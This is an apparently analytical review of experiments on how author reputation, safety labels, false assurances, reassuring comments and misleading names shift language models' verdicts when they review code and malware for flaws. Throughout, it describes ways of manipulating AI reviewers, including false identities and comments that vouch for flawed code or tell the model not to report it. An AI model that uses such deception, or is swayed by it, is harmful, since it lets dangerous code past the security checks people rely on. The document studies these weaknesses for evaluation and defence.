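Suspicious use of system functions has a weight of 2.2, a network address 1.0 and a benign indicator −1.5. At severity 3, each weight is multiplied by 1. A file with one claim of suspicious function use and one of a network address, both at severity 3, scores 3.2, just above the alert threshold of 3.025 that Choi set for the model GLM-5.2. Adding one benign indicator at the same severity lowers the score to 1.7, and the file passes as benign.

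Choi's examples of benign indicators include "trusted signatures" and "known publishers". A publisher name that is merely claimed can therefore reduce a model's suspicion as much as an authenticated signature, if the model accepts the claim. The added material did not clearly affect this design's recall, which changed by 0.4 points (interval −4.1 to 4.9). However, its average recall was lower to begin with, and direct verdicts were more accurate overall for all six models.

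Models that give accurate verdicts may still be relying on names. Choi lists product names and publishers among the clues that may have let models recognise files without interpreting their behaviour. The collection also contained other shortcuts. A simple classifier averaged 93.6% across malicious and harmless Windows files using only processor type, file size, randomness of the contents, and whether the file was compressed and signed. The six models averaged 92.4% with direct verdicts.

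No published study appears to have varied the vendor's name alone in a binary and measured the change in a language model's verdict. The question could be settled with four versions of each file: one with neither a name nor a story, one with each on its own, and one with both. Write R(n, s) for recall, where n is 1 if the name is present and s is 1 if the story is. The effect of the name alone is then

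R(0, 0) − R(1, 0),

whereas the false-identity experiment measured the combined change, R(0, 0) − R(1, 1). The combined change could be large even if the name did nothing without the story.

Such a test would need both harmless and malicious files, and several kinds of name. If famous, obscure and invented companies all lowered recall equally, the models would be responding to the field being filled in rather than to the company's reputation. Editing the company field in a signed file also invalidates the signature, and the model might react to that instead. Changing the name in the extracted text, as *MARS* did with its added material, would avoid this problem.

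The test would also need more files than the false-identity experiment had. In the exact form of McNemar's test, at least six verdicts must change, all in the same direction, for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. Six of 35 files is 17%, so the test could not detect an effect smaller than 17 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 4.4 points, the size *MARS* found, would require about 140 malicious files for each model, and more if any verdicts changed the other way.

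## Author reputation and the threshold for raising an alarm

The test that is missing for vendor names in binaries has been done for author reputation in source code. Shahriar and colleagues credited the same function once to an impressive author and once to an unimpressive one, and many verdicts changed. The C and C++ functions have harmless counterparts, which help show whether the models got worse at finding flaws or only more reluctant to report them.

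### The same function with two authors

In the security wording, the two authors were the Project Zero engineer and the new graduate. In the performance wording, they were the long-time contributor known for fast code and the newcomer known for slow code. Five of the eight models were open, meaning anyone can download them, and the other three, GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were commercial.

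The table gives the recall gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the model flagged more flawed functions when the request credited them to the less impressive author.

| Model | Security wording, C/C++ | Performance wording, C/C++ | Security wording, Java | Security wording, Python |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.6 | 20.9 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.6 | 45.9 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
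| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.9 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 21.6 | 11.2 | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 17.4 | 5.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | 1.1 | −5.4 | −3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −9.7 | −5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Mistral's gap of 23.5 points amounts to about 100 of the 435 flawed C and C++ functions. Most of the gap comes from naming the security engineer as the author, which lowered recall to 64.1%, from 81.6% with no author named. Naming the graduate raised it only to 87.6%. With the performance wording, the newcomer had the larger effect, raising recall by 15 points, while the experienced contributor lowered it by 10.

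The performance wording mattered more than the security wording in four of the five open models, even though a reputation for slow code reveals little about security. Llama 3.3 flagged 39.4% of the flawed functions when they came from the experienced contributor and 85.3% when they came from the newcomer. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that almost any statement about the author can sway these models.

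Part of this may be due to the wording of the newcomer's description. It mentioned "memory bottlenecks", which could have directed the model towards memory errors, which make up many of the vulnerabilities in C. Llama 3.3's gap under this wording was only 25.0 points in Java and 19.2 in Python, languages that manage memory automatically. The smaller gaps fit this explanation, but the Java and Python functions also came from a different collection from the C functions.

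The author effect also varied with the kind of flaw. The researchers divided the 14 most common kinds in the C and C++ set into those that require a reviewer to reason about the program's state and those that a reviewer can recognise from a familiar pattern. The average author effect was 17.0 points for the first group and 8.6 for the second. Division by zero was the most affected, at 24.3 points, and freeing the same memory twice was the least, at 5.0. The flaw in `set_name` is an out-of-bounds write, which was among the less affected kinds, at 8.6 points. Some kinds had only about ten examples, so the exact order means little.

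### Changes that cancel out

In C and C++, Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows gaps of less than one point between the engineer and the graduate. Under the security wording, however, its verdict changed with the author on 27 flawed functions. It flagged 12 only when they were attributed to the graduate and 15 only when they were attributed to the engineer. Most of these changes cancel out in the recall gap, which reflects a net difference of only three functions.

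Shahriar and colleagues attribute the 27 changes to two opposing influences of similar size. Ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern, since 27 functions are only 6% of the set. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) measured that variation by asking models that judge code to choose the better of two answers to a programming task, then repeating the identical request. A GPT model made the same choice for 85% of pairs in code generation, 93% in code repair and 70% in test writing. These rates don't carry over directly to flagging flaws, which is a different task, but they suggest that changes in 6% of functions would not be unusual.

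Shahriar and colleagues also repeated their experiment three times on 360 of the C and C++ functions, leaving out Gemini because it was slow. Claude's author gaps were again indistinguishable from zero. When they set the models' randomness to its minimum, Claude's gap under the security wording reversed direction. To separate an author effect from random variation, one would have to repeat each request with the same author and count how many verdicts change anyway. Only changes beyond that number could be due to the author.

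The effect is clearer in GPT 5.2. Under the security wording, 23 flawed functions changed from "safe" for the graduate to "vulnerable" for the engineer, and five changed the other way. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in a thousand tries. The Java and Python results point in the same direction, though the gap in the smaller repeated test was not clearly different from zero.

Naming either author made Claude flag more code. The recall gap misses this larger effect because it compares the two authors only with each other. With no author named, Claude flagged 73.1% of the flawed C and C++ functions and 63.5% of the harmless ones. Naming the engineer raised these figures to 83.2% and 79.5%, and naming the graduate raised them to 82.5% and 77.9%.

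In Java, the engineer's name raised recall from 54.2% to 70.8%, while the graduate's raised it only to 61.0%. The researchers don't explain why some models flag more of the impressive author's code. Perhaps the words "Project Zero" prompt some models to look for vulnerabilities, since finding them is that team's job. If so, the security wording tests the effect of a reminder about security as well as the author's reputation. Claude could be reassured too. In a simulated attack, a false author identity turned 23% of its correct flags into "safe" verdicts, though that figure includes any verdicts that would have changed on a rerun.

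### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, provides a way to separate a greater readiness to flag code from an improvement in skill. It assumes that the reviewer has some degree of suspicion about each function and flags every function above a threshold. The suspicion scores of harmless functions form one bell curve, and those of flawed functions form another of the same width. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

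d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. A reviewer that flags 84% of flawed functions and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2. One that flags 84% of both has a d′ of 0, because its flags carry no information. The same two rates give the threshold, c:

c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

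A threshold of 0 lies midway between the curves. The reviewer flags more readily if its threshold is negative and less readily if it is positive.

Shahriar and colleagues do not calculate d′, but their appendix gives the rates it requires. Take Llama 3.3 under the performance wording. For the experienced contributor, its recall was 39.40% and its false positive rate 35.27%, so

d′ = −0.27 − (−0.38) = 0.11 and c = −½ × (−0.27 − 0.38) ≈ 0.32.

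For the newcomer, the rates were 85.25% and 79.86%, so

d′ = 1.05 − 0.84 = 0.21 and c = −½ × (1.05 + 0.84) ≈ −0.94.

The threshold moved by more than a standard deviation, while discrimination stayed close to zero. The table gives the same calculation for three other models under the security wording.

| Model | Credited author | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
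| Mistral Small 3 | Security engineer | 64.06% | 63.68% | 0.01 | −0.35 |
| | New graduate | 87.59% | 88.74% | −0.06 | −1.18 |
| GPT 5.2 | Security engineer | 94.00% | 90.30% | 0.26 | −1.43 |
| | New graduate | 89.63% | 84.49% | 0.25 | −1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 73.10% | 63.45% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| | Security engineer | 83.22% | 79.54% | 0.14 | −0.89 |
| | New graduate | 82.49% | 77.93% | 0.16 | −0.85 |

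With 435 functions of each kind, the margin of error on each d′ is about ±0.2, so the differences in that column may be due to chance. That includes Claude's drop from 0.27 to 0.14, which would halve its discrimination if real. The changes in threshold are much clearer for Mistral, and for Claude when requests with an author are compared with the request without one.

The pattern also holds for the other cues in the study. Shahriar and colleagues plotted the change in false positive rate against the change in recall for all 48 combinations of model, cue and wording in C and C++. The slope was 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073). When a cue led a model to flag ten more of every hundred flawed functions, the model also flagged about ten more of every hundred harmless ones. The researchers compare this effect to a volume knob, because it changes how readily a model labels code vulnerable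 without making it a better detector.

### Flags that name the wrong flaw

The models' explanations support this interpretation. The researchers examined nine flawed functions that GPT 5.2 had judged safe when the request named no author and when it credited the graduate, but flagged when it credited the engineer. All nine flags count as correct under the usual scoring, but GPT named the actual flaw in two, was partly right in two and was clearly wrong in five.

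One of the five functions reads a saved machine-learning model without checking that certain names in the file are unique, so a file with duplicate names crashes the program. GPT missed this bug both with and without the engineer's name on the code. It judged the function's use of pointers safe when no author was named, but flagged a nonexistent pointer problem when the code was attributed to the engineer.

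Nine functions is a small sample, and the study does not report how often GPT names the wrong flaw when no cue has changed its verdict. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured this for other models by checking explanations against the repairs. With a neutral request, the explanation described an unrelated problem in 46% of Claude Opus 4.5's correct flags and 71% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Five wrong out of nine, or 56%, falls within that range. Flags that a cue produces may therefore be no worse than those these models produce without one, though both often come with the wrong explanation. This similarity fits a shift in threshold, which would add flags of the usual quality.

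### What near-chance reviewers can show

All these results come from models that could barely do the task. The C and C++ set was balanced, so precision was recall divided by the sum of recall and the false positive rate. Precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in the author experiments, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. A reviewer with a d′ of 0.2 and the best possible threshold would classify about 54% of the functions correctly.

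This makes the slope of 0.994 less informative than it looks. If a reviewer can hardly tell flawed functions from harmless ones, its recall and false positive rate are nearly equal at every threshold, so they have to rise and fall together. Suppose that a reassuring author raises the threshold from 0 to 0.5 and leaves d′ unchanged. The effect depends on how good the reviewer was:

| | Recall | False positive rate |
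|---|---:|---:|
| Weak reviewer (d′ = 0.2) | 54% → 34% | 46% → 27% |
| Strong reviewer (d′ = 2) | 84% → 69% | 16% → 7% |

The weak reviewer's recall and false positive rate fall by almost the same amount. The strong reviewer's recall falls by 15 points and its false positive rate by only 9, although its discrimination also stays constant. A threshold shift therefore produces a slope near 1 in a weak reviewer, but a different slope in a strong reviewer would not prove that the cue had damaged its discrimination.

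Discrimination also had little room to fall. If a strong reviewer normally traced a value through a function but skipped that step when a famous engineer wrote the code, its d′ would drop. A model that never traced the value successfully has no such skill to lose. The study is therefore good evidence that these cues do not make weak reviewers more skilful, since a real improvement would have raised recall faster than false positives, but it provides little evidence about whether they make strong reviewers worse.

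The test conditions may have weakened the models' performance. Each model saw one function without the rest of the program. The instructions capped explanations at ten words and told the model not to write out its thinking. The required answer format also put the verdict before the explanation, so unless a model reasoned privately first, it gave its verdict before writing anything about the code. The cap made the answers uniform in length, but it may also have made the models rely more on the author, because a model with no space to work through the code has less other evidence to use.

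Some of the flags counted as false positives may also have been correct. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 flags that their six models had raised on repaired files and found that a quarter pointed to real bugs unrelated to the repaired one. For Claude Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. These were whole files, typically about 700 lines, so they had more room for other bugs than a single function does. If even a smaller share of the false positives in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment were correct, the true d′ of the better models was higher than the published rates suggest.

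### Author comments and more capable judges

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested more skilled judges, though on ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. They took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They removed the existing comments and added one line at the top that attributed the program to an expert or a novice. Six models then judged whether each program did what the problem asked. Unlike the models in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, these models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

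If one counts a wrong program as flawed, the formulas for d′ and c apply here too. These are the averages for GPT-4o over the five languages:

| Comment | Wrong programs rejected | Right programs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.5% | 13.5% | 1.34 | 0.43 |
| Expert | 57.4% | 12.2% | 1.35 | 0.49 |
| Novice | 65.9% | 18.7% | 1.30 | 0.24 |

GPT-4o could tell right programs from wrong ones much better than chance, and the novice and expert comments barely changed that ability. They mainly moved its threshold for rejecting a program, and the novice comment moved it about three times as far as the expert one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reacted more strongly to the novice comment. It rejected 6 percentage points more of the wrong programs and 12 points more of the right ones, and its d′, which measures the ability to tell the two apart, fell slightly from 1.23 to 1.15. The expert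 comment did not make it less likely to reject programs.

Across all models and languages, the novice comment lowered trust in 95% of comparisons, by 5.6 points on average, while the expert comment had small effects in both directions. With the security wording in Shahriar and colleagues' study, by contrast, the impressive author accounted for most of the effect in several open models. The results may differ because Moon and colleagues put the claim about the author in the code rather than in the request. The choice of models may also explain the difference.

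However, the comments also made claims about the code's quality. One expert comment said that the code "guarantees a correct solution", and one novice comment said that it "might not work as intended". The judges may have reacted to these claims rather than to the author. No version named an author without such a claim, so the experiment can't give a firm figure for the effect of reputation alone.

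Writing out their reasoning did not fully protect the judges from being misled. In one published example, a model rejected a wrong program when it had no comment naming an author. When a comment attributed the same program to an expert, the model reasoned soundly about it and then declared it correct.

Blunt claims of expertise were even less effective on two widely used review tools. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that such claims did not reliably get flawed changes approved and sometimes aroused suspicion, although arguments tailored to each change usually succeeded.

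### Authority when the judge must choose

*Bias in the Loop* tested a related cue, the authority of a method rather than a person. A judge chose between two answers, one right and one wrong, with a note saying that the first followed "a standard expert handbook" and the second took an unconventional approach. Each pair had two versions, one with the right answer first and one with it second, so the note favoured the right answer half the time.

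On code generation, the note raised the accuracy of the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 61.0% to 78.1% when the right answer came first, and lowered it from 44.3% to 23.9% when the right answer came second. Averaged over both orders, accuracy went from 52.6% to 51.0%. The note made the model choose the first answer more often, which is the equivalent of a threshold shift in a two-way choice. Like most of the models Shahriar and colleagues tested, this model was close to guessing even without the note.

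The effect was similar but smaller when a note credited the first answer to AlphaCode2, a well-known AI programming system, and the second to an anonymous one. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 66.1% when the note credited the right answer to AlphaCode2, and fell from 44.3% to 38.7% when it credited the wrong one to AlphaCode2.

The GPT judge was much more accurate, at 80.0% on code generation, so its results could have shown whether authority harms a better judge. To save money, however, Zhao and colleagues reported them only for the order in which the note favoured the right answer. The handbook note raised GPT's accuracy to 84.2%, but a judge that always preferred the handbook answer would also have improved. On test writing, the same note lowered GPT's accuracy from 77.5% to 69.3%, so GPT did not simply follow it either.

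### False reassurance and stronger security reviewers

The best comparison for security is the controlled part of Alexopoulos and colleagues' study, which used 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones. It varied a statement about the code, not about its author, so the cue is closer to a label from an earlier check. The most reassuring version of the request included a claim that the file was free of a particular type of vulnerability, which was false for the vulnerable files. The table compares this version with the neutral request.

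| Model | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 0.06 → 0.25 | −1.88 → 1.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% | 0.00 → 0.25 | −0.48 → 1.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 0.19 → 0.12 | −1.76 → −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% | 0.23 → 0.40 | −1.58 → −0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 0.23 → 0.57 | −1.83 → −0.41 |
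| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% | 0.54 → 0.66 | −1.45 → −0.89 |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging nearly every file to flagging almost none, so its verdicts were not very informative in either case. d′ rose in five of the six models. The increases may be chance, because d′ is imprecise when the hit and false-alarm rates are both close to 100%, but these figures give no evidence that reassurance made the models worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

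The two newest models identified the actual flaw in slightly more of the vulnerable files after the reassurance than with the neutral request. With the neutral request, Sonnet 4.5 flagged 97.4% of these files and named the actual flaw in 42.4% of those flags, or about 41% of the files. After the reassurance, it flagged fewer files but named the actual flaw in 58.5% of its flags, or about 44% of the files. For Opus 4.5, the share of files rose from 52% to 55%. On balance, the flags that these two models dropped were mostly wrong about the flaw. Losing them still has a downside, because a flag with a wrong explanation can lead a person to look at a dangerous file.

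This did not hold for GPT-4o-mini, which correctly identified only eight of the 247 flaws after the reassurance. Opus 4.5 had the highest discrimination of the six models under the neutral request, and its threshold moved the least. One would expect this if reviewers that understand the code depend less on what they are told about it. The evidence is weak because the comparison covers only six models, and even Opus 4.5, with a d′ of 0.54, discriminated much less well than the strong reviewer in the worked example.

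## Safety labels, comments and names inside the code

Safety labels, comments and function names describe the code itself, unlike claims about its author, so a model can often check them against the code. Experimental results differ on how often models do this, partly because only some cues refer to a particular line.

### Labels from an earlier check

Shahriar and colleagues labeled every function SAFE in one request and VULNERABLE in another, attributing both verdicts to a supposed automated analysis, so the labels carried no information about which functions were flawed. They did the same with the weaker wording about pre-merge checks. The table gives the gaps between the paired labels in percentage points for C and C++. A positive number means the model flagged more functions under the alarming label.

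| Model | SAFE or VULNERABLE: recall gap | SAFE or VULNERABLE: gap in false positive rate | Passed or failed checks: recall gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 40.9 | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 25.4 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 27.7 | 24.4 | 9.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 | 21.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.1 | 32.4 | 10.1 |
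| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which showed almost no net effect of the author in C and C++, had the second-largest gap for explicit labels. Compared with no label, SAFE lowered its recall by 12 points and VULNERABLE raised it by 16. The gap in its false positive rate was even larger than in its recall, so the VULNERABLE label did not make it better at finding flaws.

GPT 5.2 reacted in the opposite direction. SAFE left its recall almost unchanged, while VULNERABLE lowered it by 9 points. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the explicit label made the model suspicious, but they did not test this. Mistral Small 3 flagged less code after VULNERABLE than after SAFE, yet it flagged much more after a failed check than after a passed one. It showed the same reversal in Java and Python. A model's response to one wording therefore does not reliably predict its response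 to another.

The weaker wording, which reports a passed or failed check instead of an explicit SAFE or VULNERABLE, had a smaller effect on most models. The difference came mainly from the reassuring labels. Averaged over five models, an explicit SAFE moved recall by 11 points and a passed check moved it by 4, while an alarming label moved it by 8 in either wording. Discounting a passed check is reasonable, since the check may not look for the flaw being judged. Treating a failed check like an explicit VULNERABLE is harder to justify, because code can fail a check over something unrelated.

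As with authors, labels mattered more for flaws that a reviewer has to reason about than for flaws with a familiar pattern. Explicit labels had an average effect of 19.7 points on the first kind and 12.6 points on the second.

### True and false notes about the same operation

Liu and Gao tested true and false notes about individual operations, which point a model to particular lines in a way that a bare label does not. The functions came from PrimeVul, a public collection that pairs flawed functions with their repaired versions. PrimeVul also supplied the C and C++ functions in the label experiment. Liu and Gao used 916 pairs and eleven model configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) from four vendors. They ran 16,572 audits, each producing one verdict on one function. The models had to reason step by step and cite line numbers before giving a verdict.

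The main comparison used 187 of the pairs. Liu and Gao kept the other 729 for checking whether results held up and for testing countermeasures. They set up six conditions:

- no notes
- all the true notes that their analyser produced
- true notes about the operations that the repair affected
- true notes about other operations
- false assurances, for flawed functions
- false alarms, for repaired functions

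For example, a true note on the flawed version of `set_name` would be that nothing limits `len` before the copy. A false assurance would be that an earlier line checks `len`, when that line actually does something else. On the repaired version, a true note would be that there is a length check, and a false alarm would be that there is none. A model could refute either false note by reading the function. Because Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations, the presence of notes alone cannot explain the differences they found.

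Showing all of the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 points in the two configurations given this test, a difference that could be due to chance.

False assurances did more harm: DeepSeek Chat found 75% of 83 flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. It found ten of the functions only with the true notes and one only with the false assurances. Liu and Gao then tested seven newer models. Detection rates fell by 19 percentage points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7 Flash and 13 for Qwen3.7 Max, while the other three models showed no significant loss. The 19-point drop is the largest of eleven results from small samples, so it probably overstates the typical effect. When the researchers pooled their sets of functions, the drop was 8 points for both DeepSeek Chat, over 290 flawed functions, and Qwen Plus, over 224.

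False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and in two they raised it. DeepSeek Chat correctly judged 67% of the repaired functions safe when the notes were true and 79% when they were false alarms. In its written answers, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Kimi K3 disputed 61% and 24%. The actual rates are somewhat higher, because Liu and Gao counted disputes by searching for typical phrases and missed about a quarter of them.

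The answers suggest why the two kinds of note had such different effects. After an alarm, a model typically examined the flagged operation, found the supposedly missing check, and called the note a false positive. After an assurance, it more often repeated the note as fact and moved on to other operations.

The models may also find false assurances harder to refute than false alarms, since a reader must establish that a check is absent rather than find one that is present. This seems to be a smaller part of the explanation, because DeepSeek Chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms when asked in a separate request only to check each note. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so its resistance to false alarms may come partly from a general scepticism about warnings.

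Qwen Plus and Kimi K2.6 did not fit the pattern. Qwen Plus's responses disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. The false assurances did not lower its score in the main comparison, but lowered it by 11 points on 300 new pairs. Kimi K2.6 flagged most functions whatever the notes contained, and neither kind of false note had much effect on it.

### Why the asymmetry does not fit a threshold shift

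If notes only changed a model's readiness to flag code, assurances would produce fewer flags and alarms would produce more. The figures for DeepSeek Chat show how far the results depart from this. With true notes, it flagged 75% of the flawed functions and 33% of the repaired ones. The false assurances cut the first figure to 64%, which corresponds to a rise in the threshold of

z(75%) − z(64%) = 0.67 − 0.36 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations.

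A false alarm of equal strength would lower the threshold by the same amount, raising the false positive rate from 33% (z = −0.44) to about 45% (z ≈ −0.1). The rate actually fell to 21%.

Liu and Gao measure this asymmetry across models by asking how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

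The first bracket uses flawed functions and the second uses repaired ones. A is zero if both kinds of note sway a model equally. Comparing accuracy alone would be misleading, because a model that already flags nearly every function can flag few more after an alarm.

The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they committed to a written analysis plan before testing the seven newer models. In those models, false assurances raised the share of safe verdicts by 11 points on average, and false alarms lowered the share of vulnerable verdicts by 6 points. The mean of A was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24.

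Both kinds of false note produced more safe verdicts, so a higher threshold for reporting a flaw after any false note could also explain the result. It is hard to see why a warning would raise that threshold, although GPT 5.2 did react that way to the VULNERABLE label. Liu and Gao gave false assurances only to flawed functions and false alarms only to repaired ones, so their figures cannot show directly whether the notes changed how well models tell the two apart.

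A further test could settle this by giving flawed functions a false alarm that an unrelated check is missing. A model that reads the code would dismiss the alarm and still find the real flaw, whereas a model whose threshold for reporting flaws had risen would miss more of them. For now, the best evidence that models check the code is that their answers quote the lines falsely reported as missing.

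The VULNERABLE label raised the number of flags in most of the models Shahriar and colleagues tested, while Liu and Gao's alarms did not. A likely reason is that the label named no operation, so a model could refute it only by judging the whole function safe. The label experiment also tightly limited the models' answers, leaving them little room to refute anything. The two studies used mostly different models, so the form of the cue may not fully explain the difference.

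### Comments that vouch for the code

A comment inside the file can contain the same claims as a label or a note. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that such comments had no significant effect on any of eight models. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known flaw, and compared a version without comments with one whose comments presented the code as safe, for example by citing an earlier security review. The table shows how many flaws each model found only without the comments (lost) and only with them (gained).

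| Model | Recall without comments | Recall with comments | Lost | Gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
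| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

Together, the models lost 48 detections and gained 53 in 773 comparisons, so an average loss of more than a few percentage points is unlikely for these programs and comments.

The results for single models are much less conclusive. Thornton calculates that the test would almost certainly have detected a 10-point drop, but this assumes that comments never change a verdict in the other direction. Llama 3.3 changed its verdict on 23 programs, and at least 17 of those changes would have had to be losses, a net loss of 11 points, for the result to be significant. For Claude Opus 4.6, six losses and no gains would have been enough. The test could therefore have missed an effect the size of Liu and Gao's pooled 8 points in Llama 3.3, but probably not in Claude.

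The scoring may also have hidden some losses in detection. Thornton counted a flaw as found if the answer contained any of a list of keywords for it, so an answer that repeated a comment's claim that, for example, injection was impossible could count as a detection. This error can happen only when there is a comment to repeat, so it would not cancel out between the two versions, although Thornton argues that any scoring bias does because the same keywords apply to both. In an audit, Thornton found the error in one of 14 answers to the more elaborate comments, a sample too small to rule out a rate of one in five. The study had no harmless programs, so it cannot show whether comments changed the false positive rate.

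Other experiments did find an effect. Moon and colleagues asked models whether contest programs were correct and found that the strongest reassuring cue was the comment "correct code". The table compares programs with and without this comment, averaged over C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. As before, d′ measures discrimination and c the threshold.

| Model | Wrong programs rejected | Right programs rejected | d′ | c |
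|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 60% → 49% | 14% → 7% | 1.35 → 1.42 | 0.41 → 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% → 56% | 21% → 12% | 1.23 → 1.32 | 0.20 → 0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% → 63% | 35% → 18% | 1.20 → 1.23 | −0.22 → 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% → 56% | 48% → 20% | 0.84 → 0.98 | −0.38 → 0.35 |

The comment shifted every model's threshold for calling code vulnerable but left its ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code about the same. For GPT-4o, the comment shifted the threshold roughly five times as much as crediting the program to an expert did. Writing out their reasoning did not protect the models here either. Like a SAFE label, the comment did not identify a particular line for them to check.

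Comments that describe the wrong task could also mislead these models. When Moon and colleagues added such comments, the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted fell by 22 to 27 percentage points, depending on the language. Some suspicion is understandable, since the comment might mean that the programmer submitted a solution to the wrong problem.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested seven models on 100 abusive scripts. Reassuring comments lowered some models' detection rates, in one case from 90% to 67%, but repeating them heavily made several models more likely to flag the scripts. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), cited by Liu and Gao, used comments with false safety claims to get flawed code past detectors.

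Sample size alone does not explain why Thornton's result differs, because Cloudflare also used 100 files. The age of the models does not explain it either. The judges in the "correct code" experiment were older than Thornton's commercial models, but Thornton's three open models date from about the same period as those judges and also showed no net loss.

The kind of comment may matter more. Thornton's published example combines a claim of earlier approval with an order not to report the flaw. Developers train models to resist orders in untrusted text, and a model that detects one may give less weight to the rest of the comment. Thornton also tested comments that only misdescribed what the code did, which are closer to Liu and Gao's false assurances. Recall fell by about 1 to 4 points in all five commercial models with these comments. Drops this small could be due to chance, especially since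 all five models judged the same programs.

The most plausible explanation is that the flaws in Thornton's programs were easy to see. The programs were only 15 to 60 lines long, and ordinary scanning tools could detect every flaw. The commercial models found about nine in ten without comments, and even truthful comments that warned of the flaw raised their recall by no more than 3 points. By contrast, a model has to work out a case in which a contest program fails to reject it as wrong, and has to judge a script's purpose to flag it as abusive. A comment probably has more influence when the model can't quickly reach a verdict from the code. The larger effect of labels on flaws that require reasoning fits this account, but none of these studies compared the effect of the same comment on easy and hard flaws.

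This explanation doesn't easily account for the open models. Without comments in the code, they missed between 28% and 47% of the flaws, so the task was not easy for them, yet they too showed no net loss. Each changed between 22 and 29 verdicts, but in both directions. Thornton ran each request only once, so it is unclear how many of these changes came from the comments rather than ordinary variation between runs.

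### Renamed variables and functions

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested how names affect models of the GPT-4 generation. The researchers replaced meaningful names with random ones, which shows how much a model relies on names. They also named safe functions `vulnerable` and unsafe ones `non_vulnerable`, which shows how far a false name can mislead it. After changes to function or variable names, models gave wrong answers in 26% of cases.

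This result was an early warning, but it is imprecise because the researchers tried each change on only 12 programs. At the recommended settings, all five of the best models they tested also gave inconsistent answers to at least one request when it was repeated ten times. Two of the five, including GPT-4, still did so with randomness set to its minimum. Some of the 26% may therefore be unrelated to the names.

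Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with newer models. They renamed variables, methods and classes in the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of more than 2,000 Java test cases. The table shows six of the ten models for which they published results. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. The last column gives the number of false alarms per real flaw, calculated as recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

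| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | False alarms per 100 real flaws |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.78 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.84 | 28 → 32 |
| o3-mini | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 20 → 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.96 → 0.95 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 37 → 32 |
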